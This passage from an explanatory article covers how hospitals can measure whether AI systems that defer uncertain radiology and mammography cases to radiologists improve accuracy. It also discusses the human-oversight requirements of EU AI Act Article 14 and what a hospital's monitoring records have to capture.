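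The hospital can also calculate the effect of deferral for separate groups of patients. Palomba and colleagues did this for a model that detects airspace opacity on chest X-rays. When the model decided 80% of cases and deferred the rest, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred cases by about 26 percentage points for men. The effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. They conclude that deferral helped men but not women, but the data show only that a benefit for women remains unproven. A hospital that saw this pattern should still investigate.

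Sometimes the model's answers to deferred cases are unavailable, for instance because the vendor won't release them, and a hospital seldom knows what the radiologist would have said about the cases the model kept. In this situation, Palomba and colleagues compare cases just either side of the confidence threshold, a method economists call regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 0.9, a scan with a confidence of 0.899 hardly differs from one with 0.901, but the radiologist reads the first and the model reads the second. Any jump in accuracy at the threshold is therefore due to who read the scan.

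Suppose a hospital defers scans to a radiologist when the model's confidence is below 0.90. Of 400 scans just below this threshold, the radiologist reads 360 (90%) correctly. Of 400 just above it, the model reads 348 (87%) correctly. Deferral seems to add three percentage points of accuracy at the threshold, which suggests that the hospital should defer somewhat more. This difference estimates the gain in accuracy from one more review slot, but its 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 points. The hospital would need about 900 scans on each side to reduce the standard error to 1.5 points, half the estimated effect.

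Palomba and colleagues had the same problem. On artificial data, the method produced the right pattern, with the effect near zero where system accuracy was highest. On real data sets, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The method also gives no information about cases far from the threshold, and it fails if the two groups aren't alike. For example, if staff can see the scores and move worrying scans into the review pile, the scans left just above the threshold will be the easier ones. The calculations assume that deferring one patient's scan doesn't affect other patients, which isn't true if deferred scans have to queue.

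Both comparisons need the true diagnosis for every case, whether the model or a clinician decided it. Missed cancers come to light late, so an early comparison would leave out many of the errors on scans the model cleared.

The radiologist's answers already reflect any reaction to the handover, which makes the estimate realistic. To learn whether a different message would have worked better, the hospital would have to vary the message at random.

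### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon require oversight of many of these systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures have to fit the risk, the context and how independently the system works. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves
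- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that it was in force by the end of July. The Council's announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices under the later date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

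Even that date is uncertain for hospitals. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, points to a separate proposal from December 2025 to make the medical device rules the main framework for medical AI. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, medical AI would then no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, though the European Commission could bring some of them back.

If Article 14 does apply, a system that decides on its own the cases it does not defer can probably still comply. The article's wording requires effective oversight of the system, but not that a person approve every output. The Act includes an explicit requirement of that kind for remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

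The requirement that a person be able to override a particular answer is harder to meet. If the software sends a woman a normal result within seconds and no radiologist opens the mammogram, nobody can realistically reverse it. A hospital could hold normal results for a day, have a radiologist check a random sample and those closest to the threshold, and give a named doctor the authority to send all scans back to human readers. Regulators may or may not consider this sufficient.

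Having a person read every scan doesn't guarantee effective oversight. In PRAIM, half of the readings of examinations tagged normal took 16 seconds or less. That may be enough for an obviously healthy scan, but a radiologist who trusts the tag could follow the procedure and still catch very little.

### What a monitoring plan must record

A hospital can't reconstruct most of this information later, so it has to decide what to save before the system goes live.

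| Record | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| Score, threshold and software version for every scan | To compare cases near the threshold and to notice when an update changes the routing |
| The model's answer on deferred scans, hidden from the reader | To measure the effect of deferral |
| Who read the scan, when, and what the screen showed | To detect fatigue, drift and automation bias |
| The reader's answer before and after any alert | To count the errors that the software corrected and those it caused |
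| Time spent waiting and reading | To set the threshold and plan staffing |
| Scanner, site and patient group | To find changes in the data and unequal error rates |
| Confirmed diagnosis and its date, for kept and deferred scans alike | To calculate every error rate |

Software updates can change which scans get a second reader. The PRAIM software was updated ten times in 20 months, and three of those updates changed the models themselves. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the program that MASAI used. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. This is an improvement, but it would change the routing at a hospital that used the score to decide which scans get a second reader. The hospital should test each update on archived scans before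 switching, and reset the threshold if necessary, as it would for a new scanner.

PRAIM also shows why studies should record whether people used the system as intended. It identified the switching between viewers through conversations with radiologists, and could correct for it only because it had the software's prediction for every examination, including those read without the software.

A person needs to check a sample of the kept cases regularly. If a radiologist at the original hospital read 40 of its 800 kept scans each day, or 5%, the hospital would check 800 scans in 20 days. At the expected error rate of 3%, the radiologist should find about 24 errors. If the rate had risen to 5%, there would be about 40, which is too many to attribute to chance.

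Such checks can't protect against rare errors. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found one cancer in about every 7,700 examinations that the software had tagged normal. At 40 checks a day, a hospital would find one roughly every 190 working days. It therefore also has to link its records to a cancer registry and pool them with other hospitals' records. Even in MASAI, with about 53,000 women in each group, the results were compatible with an 18% rise in interval cancers.

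The records also have to be kept long enough to review missed cancers. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A screening programme that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have the scores and thresholds when most of the missed cancers were diagnosed.
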